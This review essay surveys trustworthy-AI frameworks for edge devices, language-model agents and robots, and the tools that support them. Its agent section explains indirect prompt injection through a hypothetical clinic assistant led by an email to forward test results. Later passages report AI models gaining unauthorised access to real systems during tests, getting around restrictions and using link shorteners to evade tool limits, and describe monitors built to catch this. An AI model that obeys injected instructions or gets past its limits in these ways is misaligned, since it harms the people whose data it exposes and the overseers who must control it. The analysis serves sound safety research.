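Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is about 2.46σ for 1,000 runs and about 3.81σ for 100,000 runs, so a hundred times as many runs makes the guarantee only 55% larger. Even 1,000 runs take 20 seconds, which is too slow for a machine that has to stop before it crushes a hand.

Certification also uses energy. For a sensor that makes one prediction a minute, the 100,000 predictions needed for a single certificate would use as much energy for computation as about ten weeks of normal operation.

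A team can reduce computation by training one small model to imitate the five, or by checking before release how well a single model's confidence matches its accuracy. The device can also limit explanations to the cases that need them. If a sensor raises two alarms a day, explaining both takes 40 seconds. *Model Compression in Practice* (Hohman, Kery and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 30 specialists at Apple, also describes gated models, in which a small model handles easy cases and calls a larger one only when its confidence is low.

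A team can also do most of the robustness work on a large computer before deployment. Certifying the model's answers to thousands of test images wouldn't cover the new images that the device receives later. A formal proof for a whole range of inputs would cover every new input in that range and require no extra computation on the device. Terrier reports that such proofs are possible in principle for some systems, such as one that prevents aircraft collisions, but that the number of combinations to check grows very quickly. The proof also has to apply to the compressed model, with its rounded weights.

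### Trusted execution environments

Many small chips use ARM's TrustZone-M as their trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. It divides the device into a secure world and a normal world. Software in the normal world can't read the secure memory and can enter the secure world only through a few fixed points. The secure world typically holds encryption keys and the code that checks the device at start-up.

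A model often doesn't fit in a device's secure world. The board that Kiri and colleagues used has 64 KB of secure working memory, and their model needs 76 KB. Putting the model's software in the secure world would also add tens of thousands of lines of code there, and an attacker who found a mistake in any of them might reach the encryption keys as well.

Their system, VECODI, therefore runs the model in normal memory that the secure world locks for the duration. One prediction works roughly like this:

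1. A user sends a signed request, and the secure world checks that the model's owner has authorised it.
2. The secure world closes part of the normal memory to all other software. The secret part of the model, its last three layers, is there in decrypted form.
3. The device reads its own sensor and runs the model without interruption.
4. The secure world signs a statement of which program and model ran and what the result was.

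The secure world needs only 1,523 lines of code for this, compared with 34,865 if the model's software ran there too. Protection adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a 1.16-second run. Signing the result takes another 230 milliseconds, so a user who wants proof of every result waits about 20% longer, although any system that signs its results has a similar delay.

The limit on authorised requests also makes it harder to copy the model by sending it thousands of queries. But while the model runs, the device ignores all interrupts for more than a second. That is fine for a camera that counts parcels but could be dangerous if the same chip also controls a motor.

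A signed result shows that the right model processed what the sensor recorded, but someone could still have held a photograph in front of the camera. Kiri and colleagues also exclude several attacks that require physical access to the device, such as measuring its power use to work out secrets or disturbing its power supply to cause errors. Attackers can often get that access in the field.

### Local data and distant devices

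Hohman and colleagues point out that when data are processed on the device, personal data never have to leave it, the device can work without an internet connection and nobody has to pay for a server. For example, a microphone that recognises coughs locally doesn't need to send anyone a recording of the bedroom.

A sensor is much easier to steal than equipment in a data centre. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists stolen devices, altered software, false sensor signals and radio jamming among the dangers, and adds that many devices rarely get security updates.

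Keeping data on devices also makes monitoring harder, because drift checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic need recent data, which the developer no longer sees. One compromise is to combine rough summaries with the randomised response method described earlier. Each week, every device could check whether its model had made low-confidence predictions unusually often, then toss a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random. If the share of "yes" answers rose from 30% to 40%, the developer could infer that the true share of devices with problems had risen from about 10% to 30%, without knowing which devices they were. The developer would still have to find the cause, probably by asking some users for data.

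After improving a model, the team has to get it onto the devices. Somvanshi and colleagues identify the security of wireless updates as a research gap. An attacker who can send a false update controls every device that accepts it. A device that never goes online may also keep a faulty model for years.

Auditors have a related problem because there may be many versions to check. Three releases of a model, each for four chips and in two number formats, make 24 versions. Kaya's results suggest an auditor can't safely test one and assume the others behave the same. Remote attestation helps a little by letting the auditor confirm which version a device has. A protected part of the chip sends the auditor a signed summary of the installed software.

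Local processing doesn't always keep data private. *Towards Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) describes voice assistants that listen for a wake word on the device and then send the recording to a company's servers. If the detector mistakes other speech for the wake word more often with some accents, the assistant sends the company more private conversations from speakers with those accents, so a fairness problem also causes a privacy problem.

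### What edge-specific surveys add

The survey of trustworthy edge intelligence by Wang and colleagues replaces the usual list of requirements with four characteristics:

- **Endogenous security** means protection that is part of the system, adapts to changes in the network and is light enough for small devices.
- **Reliability** includes answering in time and working together with other devices, as well as coping with faults.
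- **Transparency** covers both explanations that the device can afford to compute and clear information about the data.
- **Sustainability** covers energy use and battery life, and also a lasting supply of good data.

Wang and colleagues pay far more attention to deadlines and batteries than the general surveys do. They also describe a three-layer architecture. The network layer consists of the devices and nearby servers that collect and process data. The technology layer provides methods for security and interpretability, and the application layer contains services such as self-driving cars. Separating the layers helps a team see where a fault could arise. For example, a car might brake late because of a slow model, a busy server or a bad connection.

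The four characteristics do not include fairness, accountability or human oversight. Wang and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one that achieves its predefined goals while minimising risks and hazards. A doorbell camera that reliably recognised only light-skinned visitors could meet that definition if its goals did not include recognising other visitors and nobody had counted their exclusion as a hazard.

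Hutiri and Ding help explain such omissions by comparing the seven European requirements with five properties that engineers expect of connected devices: privacy, reliability, resilience, safety and security. Only two of the seven, robustness and privacy, match any of the five. They find that many reviews of edge intelligence cover only those five properties, so fairness and accountability are easily overlooked when a model moves from a server to a device.

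*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower review that covers attacks on models running on the device and defences against those attacks.

| Target or type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Private data | 2 | 10 |
| Physical access | 2 | 3 |
| Tampering with the model | 2 | 3 |
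| Availability, for example draining the battery | 1 | 0 |

More than half of the defence papers aim to protect a company's model from theft, which does little for the people who use the device. The zero for manipulated inputs is partly due to the review's scope, because the main defence, adversarial training, takes place before deployment and the review excludes work on training. That protection may not survive compression, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues mention can make a model easier to attack. They limit the review to security and privacy, so it doesn't cover fairness.

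Dang and colleagues' survey covers fairness and governance, but it is mainly about many devices training a model together. It shows how a security measure can harm a minority. In an invented example, ten wristbands each send a server a proposed change to one of the model's parameters. Eight send values between 0.9 and 1.1, a wheelchair user's sends 3.0, and one controlled by an attacker sends 3.2. If the server discards the two most unusual values, it blocks the attacker, but the model also learns nothing from the wheelchair user. Dang and colleagues recommend reporting how much performance differs between devices. This would reveal that the model works badly on the wheelchair user's wristband, but to find out whether it fails wheelchair users in general, someone would need to know which other wristbands belong to wheelchair users.

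The literature on certifying embedded systems sets the strictest standards of evidence. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that aircraft engineers must justify each line of software by a requirement. Nobody can do this for an individual weight in a neural network. The survey therefore concentrates on robustness and explainability as other sources of confidence. It explicitly leaves out "embeddability", which includes whether the software behaves predictably within the memory and computing limits of the aircraft's hardware. It also leaves out error detection and fault tolerance during operation.

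A team could partly fill this gap by running the original and compressed models on the same inputs. Even if the two models agreed on all of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, the team could be 95% confident only that they differ on fewer than about 3 in 1,000, which may be enough for a doorbell but is far too weak for an aircraft.

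## Do the frameworks fit language-model agents and robots?

Kaur, Liu, Li and their colleagues mostly had in mind a model that one organisation trains for one task and then deploys, such as the skin-lesion model. But with a language-model agent, one company usually trains a general model, a second adapts it and connects it to tools, and a third uses it on its own data. The finished agent can search files, send messages or run programs. It keeps notes in a memory and may take dozens of steps before a person checks its work.

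### A system from several suppliers

In a hypothetical case, the clinic from the earlier examples buys an assistant that reads patients' emails, looks up their records and books appointments. The seller is a software firm that built the assistant on an AI company's general model. A stranger then sends an email with hidden instructions to forward recent test results to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them.

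This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It works because language models do not reliably separate their instructions from the text they are given to read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions EchoLeak, a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed it. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which about one attack in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models may do better, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had a one-in-four chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time.

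It is hard to say at which stage the clinic's system went wrong. The AI company trained a model that follows instructions in emails. The software firm let it read outside mail, open patient records and send messages, permissions that are dangerous only in combination. The clinic connected it to a real mailbox. Each could have passed its own tests, because the AI company tested the model without these tools, the software firm used invented patients, and the clinic only checked that the assistant booked the right appointments. Li and colleagues' look-up table lists relevant methods under several stages, but not which company should apply them or what it should tell the others.

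The parties may also want different things from the agent. Syed and colleagues call everyone with a claim on its behaviour a principal, including the developer, the organisation that deploys it, the operator and the user. They see deciding whose interests come first as partly a governance question, not only a technical one. They also distinguish a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. The clinic's assistant was submissive, and to make it corrigible, someone would first have to write down who has authority over what.

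### The Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle

In September 2026, Syed and colleagues proposed the Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle (TADL) for such systems. Each of its six phases ends at a gate, where a team must meet certain criteria before going on. In the table, red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Phase | Main work | Evidence to keep | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
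| Specification | Define the task, the principals, the risk tier and the applicable rules; work out likely threats | Risk assessment, document on principals, threat model, compliance checklist | Confirmed risk tier, known regulations, reviewed threat model, clear oversight requirements |
| Design | Choose the architecture; set limits on tools and memory; plan oversight and privacy protection | Architecture specification, tool-permission matrix, memory policy, oversight plan, privacy assessment | Successful safety and privacy reviews, approval of permissions and oversight plan |
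| Training and fine-tuning | Train the agent to behave safely and as intended, including in unfamiliar conditions | Record of where the training data came from, description of the training, safety results | Success on scenarios kept out of training, sufficient robustness |
| Evaluation | Red-teaming, prompt-injection and privacy attacks, tests with several agents | Test reports, analysis of failures, list of remaining risks | No unresolved critical failures; a responsible party accepts the remaining risks |
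| Deployment | Release the agent in steps with restricted capabilities; set up monitoring | Deployment plan, list of restrictions, monitoring settings, incident-response plan | Successful staging tests, active monitoring, a way to undo the release |
| Monitoring | Watch for anomalies, respond to incidents, re-evaluate after changes | Incident logs, evaluation reports | Incident rate below a set limit, evaluations on schedule |

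How much evidence a team needs depends on the risk tier. The four tiers range from low (drafts that a person reviews anyway) to critical (healthcare and infrastructure). In the critical tier, a person must be able to intervene before harm becomes irreversible. Syed and colleagues sensibly base the time limit for intervening on the fastest credible way the system could cause harm, rather than setting one limit for all systems.

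The framework's main example is an agent that turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Its tool-permission matrix lets it read patient data but write only drafts, and a physician must approve each note. The matrix is probably the most useful part of the framework. If the clinic's assistant had lacked permission to write to outside addresses, the attack would have failed even though the email had fooled the model.

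The example's measure of performance could also mislead the hospital. Syed and colleagues propose counting physicians' substantial edits as a sign of how well the agent is doing. But a physician who is tired of approving notes may stop reading them and so make no edits, which would make the agent appear to perform best when human review had failed.

Syed and colleagues state that nobody has tested or validated TADL in a real deployment, and that it should not be presented as an established method. Several of its gates also require a team to meet thresholds, but the paper includes no suggested values for them.

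The example covers every phase except training. A hospital that buys an agent couldn't complete that phase, because only the company that trained the general model knows where its data came from. So even a life cycle written for agents has a phase that works only if one organization builds the whole system. The hospital could ask its suppliers for the missing records and list any refusal among the remaining risks, but TADL doesn't require this.

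### The agent's own cycle

Qi and colleagues, whose survey appeared in May 2026, organise their material by what an agent does while it is working. It perceives, plans, acts, reflects and learns, then starts again. They assign controls to these steps, which might look like this for the clinic's assistant:

| Step | What the agent does | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Takes in messages and other information | Input filters, source checks | Flag an email that contains commands |
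| Plan | Works out a series of actions | Check of the plan against fixed constraints | Reject a plan to send records outside the clinic |
| Act | Uses its tools | Permissions, isolated environments, run-time safeguards | Block the outgoing message |
| Reflect | Assesses the result | Search for anomalies and conflicts with its goals | Notice that no patient asked for the records |
| Learn | Updates its memory or behaviour | (only the log that covers all steps) | Record what it saved and where it came from |

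A development life cycle takes months, and people decide when to move to the next stage. An agent can go through its own cycle every few seconds without any human decision. The two cycles therefore address different questions. The software firm decides once, during design, that the assistant may not write to outside addresses, and a program then enforces this rule every time the assistant tries to send something. The restriction works only if the firm both makes the decision and builds the program to enforce it.

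The run-time view also shows why an agent can be harder to stop safely than a car. If someone halts the assistant after it has cancelled a patient's old appointment but before it has booked a new one, the patient is left without one. Qi and colleagues therefore include ways to reverse actions among the run-time safeguards.

The two cycles meet when the agent learns. Suppose the software firm tests the assistant on Monday, and on Thursday the assistant reads an email that gives a false new address for the laboratory and saves the address in its notes. Its version number hasn't changed, but it now behaves differently than it did in the test. In Li and colleagues' life cycle, people choose the data that change a model, but here the data came from a stranger's email.

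Neither new framework fully deals with this. Syed and colleagues require a memory policy in the design phase and re-evaluation after changes to the model, tools, policy or environment, but it isn't clear whether a new memory entry counts as such a change. Qi and colleagues mention safe rules for updates in their text, but learning is the only step in their table of controls without a control of its own. A team could require human approval for any saved note that affects where the assistant sends information, or regularly rerun its tests with a copy of the current memory.

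Qi and colleagues also focus on safety, robustness, privacy and security, and treat fairness, transparency and accountability as background. An assistant could pass all the controls in the table and still give later appointments to patients who write poor English.

### What changes for robots

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world. They compare 24 elements of governance with those for ordinary AI and sort them into three groups.

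| Group | Number | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without change | 2 | Security of datasets, auditability of software |
| Reformulated | 17 | For example explainability, informed consent, bias, monitoring, response time and fail-safe mechanisms |
| Added | 5 | Physical safety, protection against attacks that cause physical effects, disclosure of the hardware's condition, auditability of hardware, reuse of materials |

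Hardware auditability is new because robots, unlike software, can't be copied exactly. An auditor can examine any copy of a program and draw conclusions about all the others. But two robots with the same program may behave differently because one has a worn joint or a badly calibrated camera, so the auditor also needs access to the particular machine and its repair records. Parts keep wearing after the audit, and Yang and colleagues want scheduled checks because a certificate becomes less reliable with age.

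Response time shows how a familiar requirement changes. In a chatbot, a slow answer is mainly annoying. For a robot that works near people, the necessary safety distance is roughly:

distance = *v*ₕ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + *v*ᵣ² / (2*a*) + margin

Here *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*ᵣ is the time the robot takes to react, *t*ₛ is the time it takes to brake, and *a* is its deceleration. The margin allows for errors in measuring positions and for a reaching arm. Yang and colleagues give an example with a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a margin of 0.33 metres:

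1.6 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.2 + 1² / (2 × 2) + 0.33 = 1.90 metres

Each additional 0.1 seconds adds 0.26 metres. If the model's developer sends out an update that recognises objects better but takes 0.3 seconds longer, the distance rises to 2.68 metres. Even though nobody at the factory has changed anything, a two-metre fenced-off area is no longer safe.

Yang and colleagues therefore want the hardware maker, the model developer, the company that assembles the system and the site operator to divide responsibility by contract during design. The contract should also specify what evidence and access each party needs. In this example, the developer would have to report the new response time before the factory installs the update. In ordinary AI, by contrast, Yang and colleagues say a single provider typically controls the model and its interface. That isn't true of the clinic's assistant, so buyers of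 software agents could use the same kind of contract.

#### How a failure spreads

Yang and colleagues describe two ways in which a failure passes from one part of a system to another. The first happens while the robot is operating. In their example, it goes like this:

1. A knock shifts the robot's camera, so the robot places an obstacle farther from its path than it really is.
2. The planning software chooses a route with too little clearance.
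3. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and the robot keeps relying on the wrong position.
4. The collision monitor uses the same wrong position and approves the route.

A separate proximity sensor could break this chain if it doesn't depend on the camera or its mount, but a second check that uses the same measurements can't. Relying on the same measurements also limits a filter that Yang and colleagues recommend, which sits between the model and the motors and replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. They write that the filter guarantees the protective distance whatever the model proposes. It does protect against bad proposals, but if the robot has the wrong position for the obstacle, the filter will calculate the wrong distance.

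The second kind of failure carries over from one stage of the life cycle to the next. A team might reward a robot for moving a box and forget to penalise it for knocking over a vase on the way. If the team uses this same objective to collect data, train the model and test the robot, the robot will appear to work at every stage. More testing wouldn't help unless someone changed the definition of success.

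Evidence can also become weaker as a robot moves from one stage to the next, because simulated and real conditions differ. Even good evidence from real trials may be weaker than it looks, because runs on the same day share the same lighting and calibration. As with the comparison of compressed models, 300 independent runs without an accident show that the accident rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. In an example by Yang and colleagues, 300 runs in 15 sessions provide only as much evidence as about 103 independent runs, which raises the limit to about 3%.

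### Harm before release

An AI system can do harm before its release, but all these life cycles treat release as the point when it starts to affect the world. Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 humanoid robot that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment. In 2026, language-model agents affected outsiders while still being tested by their developers.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the most serious of these cases, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Several of its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

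In September, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, didn't hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop the task. Its researchers also edited a transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, but the model still took offensive actions. Developers therefore have to disconnect the model, because they can't rely on telling it that its target is real.

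Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less severe behaviour by its Claude models, some of it during use by the company's own staff. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

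In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now treats internal deployment, or use by its staff, as a separate stage between research and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. The company isolates models from other systems during research, then tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely during internal deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training runs have no internet connection and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Isolation matters more than being able to stop a job, because an agent that acts every two seconds could still take about 17 more actions in that time.

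OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) for a frontier model. This would add a check within the training stage, whereas TADL has a gate only at the end of it.

Use by a developer's own staff can make a system safer as well as cause harm. OpenAI describes how it responded when models working on long tasks took misaligned actions during internal deployment. It found that the models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, a fault that short tests before release could easily have missed. OpenAI trained the models to remember better and built a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

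None of the surveys compared earlier has a separate stage for use by the developer's own staff. Li and colleagues go straight from development to deployment. TADL's stepwise release could begin with employees, but the framework requires active monitoring and an incident-response plan only at the deployment gate, after evaluation. A team could therefore follow TADL and still red-team a powerful agent without monitoring or a response plan. Qi and colleagues' cycle avoids this problem because its controls apply whenever the agent runs, including during a test. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 applies mainly to models the company has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

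### Are the older stages enough?

One could argue that the older stages are sufficient if read broadly. Staff use would then count as deployment to employees, and a test on a live website as deployment for a few minutes. Li and colleagues' deployment stage already includes monitoring, human intervention and fail-safe mechanisms, and their management stage includes sharing incident reports, as Anthropic did. The newer frameworks partly support this view. Yang and colleagues write that physical systems have the same core life-cycle stages as traditional AI, and 19 of the 24 elements in their framework have a counterpart in earlier practice.

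The July incident is a good test of this argument. Li and colleagues recommend trying a system in a simulated environment during development, before using it in the real world, and Anthropic and its partner thought they were doing that. The methods from the deployment stage might well have stopped the models. But a team that reads "deployment" broadly still has to know when a system can affect the outside world, and the misunderstanding was about whether these models could. A separate stage for staff use wouldn't have helped either, because the models were still in testing.

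The older surveys contain most of the right methods, but teams need a better rule for when to apply them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the company's later safeguards, which works regardless of which life-cycle stage people think they are in. A classifier detects when a model unexpectedly gets internet access or aggressively tests the limits of its environment. The system then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

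Developers could keep Li and colleagues' five stages and tie the controls to what a system can reach. Before the system first runs with any new tool or network connection, someone would have to set up monitoring, make sure a person can stop it, and check that it is isolated from everything else. For the clinic's assistant, this would apply the first time the software firm connected it to a real mailbox, even for a ten-minute demonstration. When two companies run a test together, they should specify in their contract which of them checks the connection.

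## Which stages and requirements lack tools and evidence?

The surveys mostly describe methods. To apply a method, a team also needs a tool, such as a program, a checklist or a template, and some reason to believe that the tool works. People who say that the field has a gap can therefore mean three different things:

- No method exists. For example, nobody has an agreed way to measure what an AI system does to a country's culture.
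- A method exists, but no usable tool. Statisticians know how to detect data drift, but a small company may have no program that does it for its own product.
- A tool exists, but no evidence that it works. Anyone can download a checklist, even if nobody has tested whether products get better when teams use it.

Missing methods require research, missing tools require engineering, and missing evidence requires trials. If the problem is that existing checklists are untested, publishing another won't help.

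### The OECD catalogue

The OECD keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which had 938 entries on 17 July 2025. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of these tools serve each objective. Transparency is the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools are for explainability or digital security, and very few are for environmental sustainability.

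The pattern is similar for technical tools, such as software libraries, and procedural tools, such as checklists and policy templates, but procedural tools cover privacy more often than robustness. Educational tools, such as courses, are the least common.

Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without checking them. Many authors treat explanation as part of transparency, so some explanation tools may carry only the transparency label. A defence against manipulated images could be labelled robustness but not security. Papademas and colleagues also counted every entry once, whether thousands of teams use the tool or none do.

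Papademas and colleagues write in their abstract that most tools and certifications concentrate on the stages after development. But their evidence on stages comes only from the 24 catalogue entries that are trust marks (schemes that certify an AI system or its maker). These most often cover validation and monitoring, and seldom planning or data collection, which is unsurprising because a certifier usually wants a finished product to examine. The other 914 tools, more than 97% of the catalogue, could be distributed quite differently across the stages.

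A trust mark could still cover the early stages by requiring records of them. Papademas and colleagues suggest asking for an impact assessment from before development began, or for proof that the team followed guidelines on inclusive data. The company with the skin-lesion model would then have had to explain where its photographs came from.

### Tools by role and stage

Kuehnert and colleagues searched the research literature for tools and recorded which stages and which people each one serves. They started with 1,313 papers, added tools from five earlier reviews, and ended with 226 tools. Only 82 of these (36.3%) have documentation that mentions any test of their usability or effectiveness.

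The check was lenient, since it accepted a test of the code or an invented case study as validation, as well as a trial in a real organisation. Model cards, for example, count as validated because of two hypothetical cases. Such a case can show how to fill in a card, but not whether anyone makes better decisions after reading it. Some of the remaining 144 tools may still work well. Experts built several of them in consultation with the people concerned, and other researchers may have tested some later.

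Most of the 82 validated tools are for technical staff. Developers can use 64 of them and designers 44, but only 15 are for an organisation's leaders, nine for end users and eight for the communities that a system affects. (Many tools serve several groups.)

The grid of six roles and nine stages has 54 cells. The cells with the most tools are those for developers at the data collection and statistical modelling stages, and for designers at the problem formulation stage. The only cell without a validated tool is the one for end users at the value-proposition stage, when an organisation decides whether it needs AI. Affected communities have only one validated tool at that stage, Microsoft's Community Jury.

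A filled cell in the review's table of examples can still contain very little of use. Model cards and one paper on AI ethics in energy systems account for seven of the 17 filled cells for end users and affected communities. Some of the tools for these groups also come too late to prevent harm. One lets people find out whether a company used their texts to train a model, and another is a browser extension that shows who may be targeting them with political advertisements.

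Few tools cover the whole life cycle. Only three validated tools address both the value proposition and monitoring. Two of these, Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist and an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, cover every stage.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

| Part of the life cycle | 24 trust marks | 82 validated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Seldom covered | Value proposition 14 (17%), problem formulation 27 (33%) |
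| Data | Seldom covered | Collection 41 (50%), processing 44 (54%) |
| Testing and validation | Among the most covered | Testing 39 (48%), validation 42 (51%) |
| Monitoring | Among the most covered | 22 (27%) |

Both studies find little for planning and a lot for validation. Their results for data and monitoring differ but are compatible, because one counts certification schemes and the other counts tools from the research literature. Together they suggest that the company with the skin-lesion model could find dozens of tools for collecting and preparing its photographs, but that a certifier might never ask whether it had used them. After release, a certifier would probably ask about monitoring, for which the company would find fewer validated tools. Deployment has fewer still, with 19 of the 82.

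The studies also differ on how often leaders are the intended users. Business leaders are among the most common target users of the trust marks, but fewer than a fifth of the validated tools are for leaders.

The two studies can only partly confirm each other. Papademas and colleagues find that few trust marks are aimed at policymakers, but Kuehnert and colleagues can't confirm this because they excluded tools for governments. They also excluded tools limited to a single explanation method, so their counts don't show whether explanation tools are scarce.

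Frameworks for trustworthy AI seem to cover planning more than later stages. In *POLARIS*, Baldassarre, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) summarise their earlier review of 138 frameworks. More than half support only the first phase of software development, in which a team works out what the system has to do. Only 5.7% cover all phases, and over 80% include no tool. Most of the advice on planning consists of principles and questions. A framework may include advice to consider fairness at the outset but no method for comparing a planned AI system with the people who now do the job.

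### What practitioners do and want

In the interview study mentioned earlier, Baldassarre and colleagues asked 34 AI practitioners (23 in a survey and 11 in interviews) what happened after they found a trustworthiness problem. Twelve said their team had dealt with it and five said a third party had. The other 17 said they had not fixed it.

The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and wanted participants who already knew something about trustworthy AI, so the wider profession may do worse. The sample also had only 34 people. Even if it had been random, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true share from about a third to two-thirds.

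Only 12 people answered the question about obstacles. Seven said a solution would have taken too long, six that it would probably have made the system perform worse, and five that no tool automated the repair. Nobody said the team had no idea what to do. It isn't clear who these 12 people are, because the interview study presents their answers as reasons for leaving a problem unsolved, while the POLARIS paper, which covers the same 34 practitioners, describes them as obstacles for people who tried to solve one. If these answers are typical, better tools would solve only part of the problem. Someone would also have to give the team more time or accept worse performance.

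The practitioners rated several hypothetical tools. Practical guidance for the whole development process got 92% positive answers, help with monitoring after release 91%, a tool that explains a finished model 82%, and a handbook matching problems with solutions 70%.

The demand for explanations is odd, because LIME had been available since 2016. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that existing tools may not fit practitioners' problems, or that practitioners may not know about them. Practitioners can therefore report that a tool is missing when they just haven't heard of it. A tool that shows how much data a team needs for each subgroup was among the least popular ideas, although this is what the skin-lesion company lacked.

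POLARIS is meant to provide the guidance these practitioners wanted. Baldassarre and colleagues looked for sources with practical advice on every phase of software development and found only three. They added material from four others and arranged everything in spreadsheets that users can filter, for instance by phase or type of attack. A developer worried about poisoned training data can look up the design phase and find, among other things, advice to check that the data sources are reliable.

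Six specialists at one company then used POLARIS, thinking aloud, while building an image-recognition system for a public body. They found the first version cumbersome, with duplicate advice and guidelines too abstract to apply. They also wanted teams to choose monitoring indicators during design, because adding missing measurements later can be expensive.

In response, the researchers simplified the spreadsheets and removed guidelines that would require a change in company policy. This makes POLARIS easier for developers to use, but it no longer covers decisions that only managers can make. The trial was meant to find out whether POLARIS helped the team, not whether it made the finished system more trustworthy, so POLARIS helps with the lack of tools but adds little evidence that such tools work.

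### What makers of medical devices disclose

A hospital buying an AI system usually has to rely on what the maker discloses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the AI-enabled medical devices it has cleared for sale. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 of these summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for AI in healthcare.

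| Principle | Examples of evidence | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 analysed | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, tests with noisy data | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions or on external data | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians, usability tests | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of patients | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
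| Traceability | Records of where data and models came from | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighted regions of an image | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Of the 1,105 summaries in Salih and colleagues' study, 714 (about 65%) contain no evidence on any principle. Salih and colleagues report a lower share, 24.7%, because they count only the 519 summaries left after excluding 586 that had no relevant evidence. No summary covered all six principles.

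Disclosure has not clearly improved. Among the 519 summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Later summaries were not significantly more likely to cover three or more principles.

These figures measure what manufacturers disclosed, not the quality of their devices. Manufacturers also send the FDA confidential documents, which Salih and colleagues did not see, so a company may have tested its device on different groups without saying so in the summary. The medical journal *BMJ* published the FUTURE-AI guideline only in 2025, so most manufacturers could not have used the published version as a template.

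But undisclosed evidence is of little use to a buyer. Salih and colleagues cite a review of 692 cleared devices by Muralidharan and colleagues, in which only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients used for validation. A clinic could therefore rarely tell from a summary whether a device had worked on patients like its own. Manufacturers that have these results could add them to the summaries without any new method or tool.

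### How people score trustworthiness

*Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviews 34 papers on evaluating and scoring trustworthy AI and divides the methods into four kinds. Conceptual proposals, the most common kind, are untested or lack the details needed to apply them. Manual methods are mostly questionnaires. Automated methods calculate a score, for example for gender bias in a language model. Semi-automated methods combine calculations with human decisions. In FairHIL, for example, users look at charts of a model's decisions, change the weight of individual features and retrain the model until they consider the result fair.

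Questionnaires can cover any requirement, but a total score may hide a failure on one of them. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions worth up to two points each, and the skin-lesion company gets full marks on nine but zero on whether its model works equally well for all skin tones. Its total is 18 out of 20, or 90%. A rule that no answer may score zero would reveal the problem.

Some questionnaires ask users how much they trust the system, which measures trust and not trustworthiness.

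Most schemes, including the European checklist ALTAI, depend on self-assessment. The barriers that McCormack and Bendechache list help explain why. Many requirements have no agreed metric or threshold, so someone has to use judgement, and the developer already has the access that outside auditors often lack. Several researchers have proposed accredited outside assessors, but mostly in conceptual papers. EU policy also relied mainly on self-assessment when the review appeared in 2024. (The next section covers mandatory assessment.)

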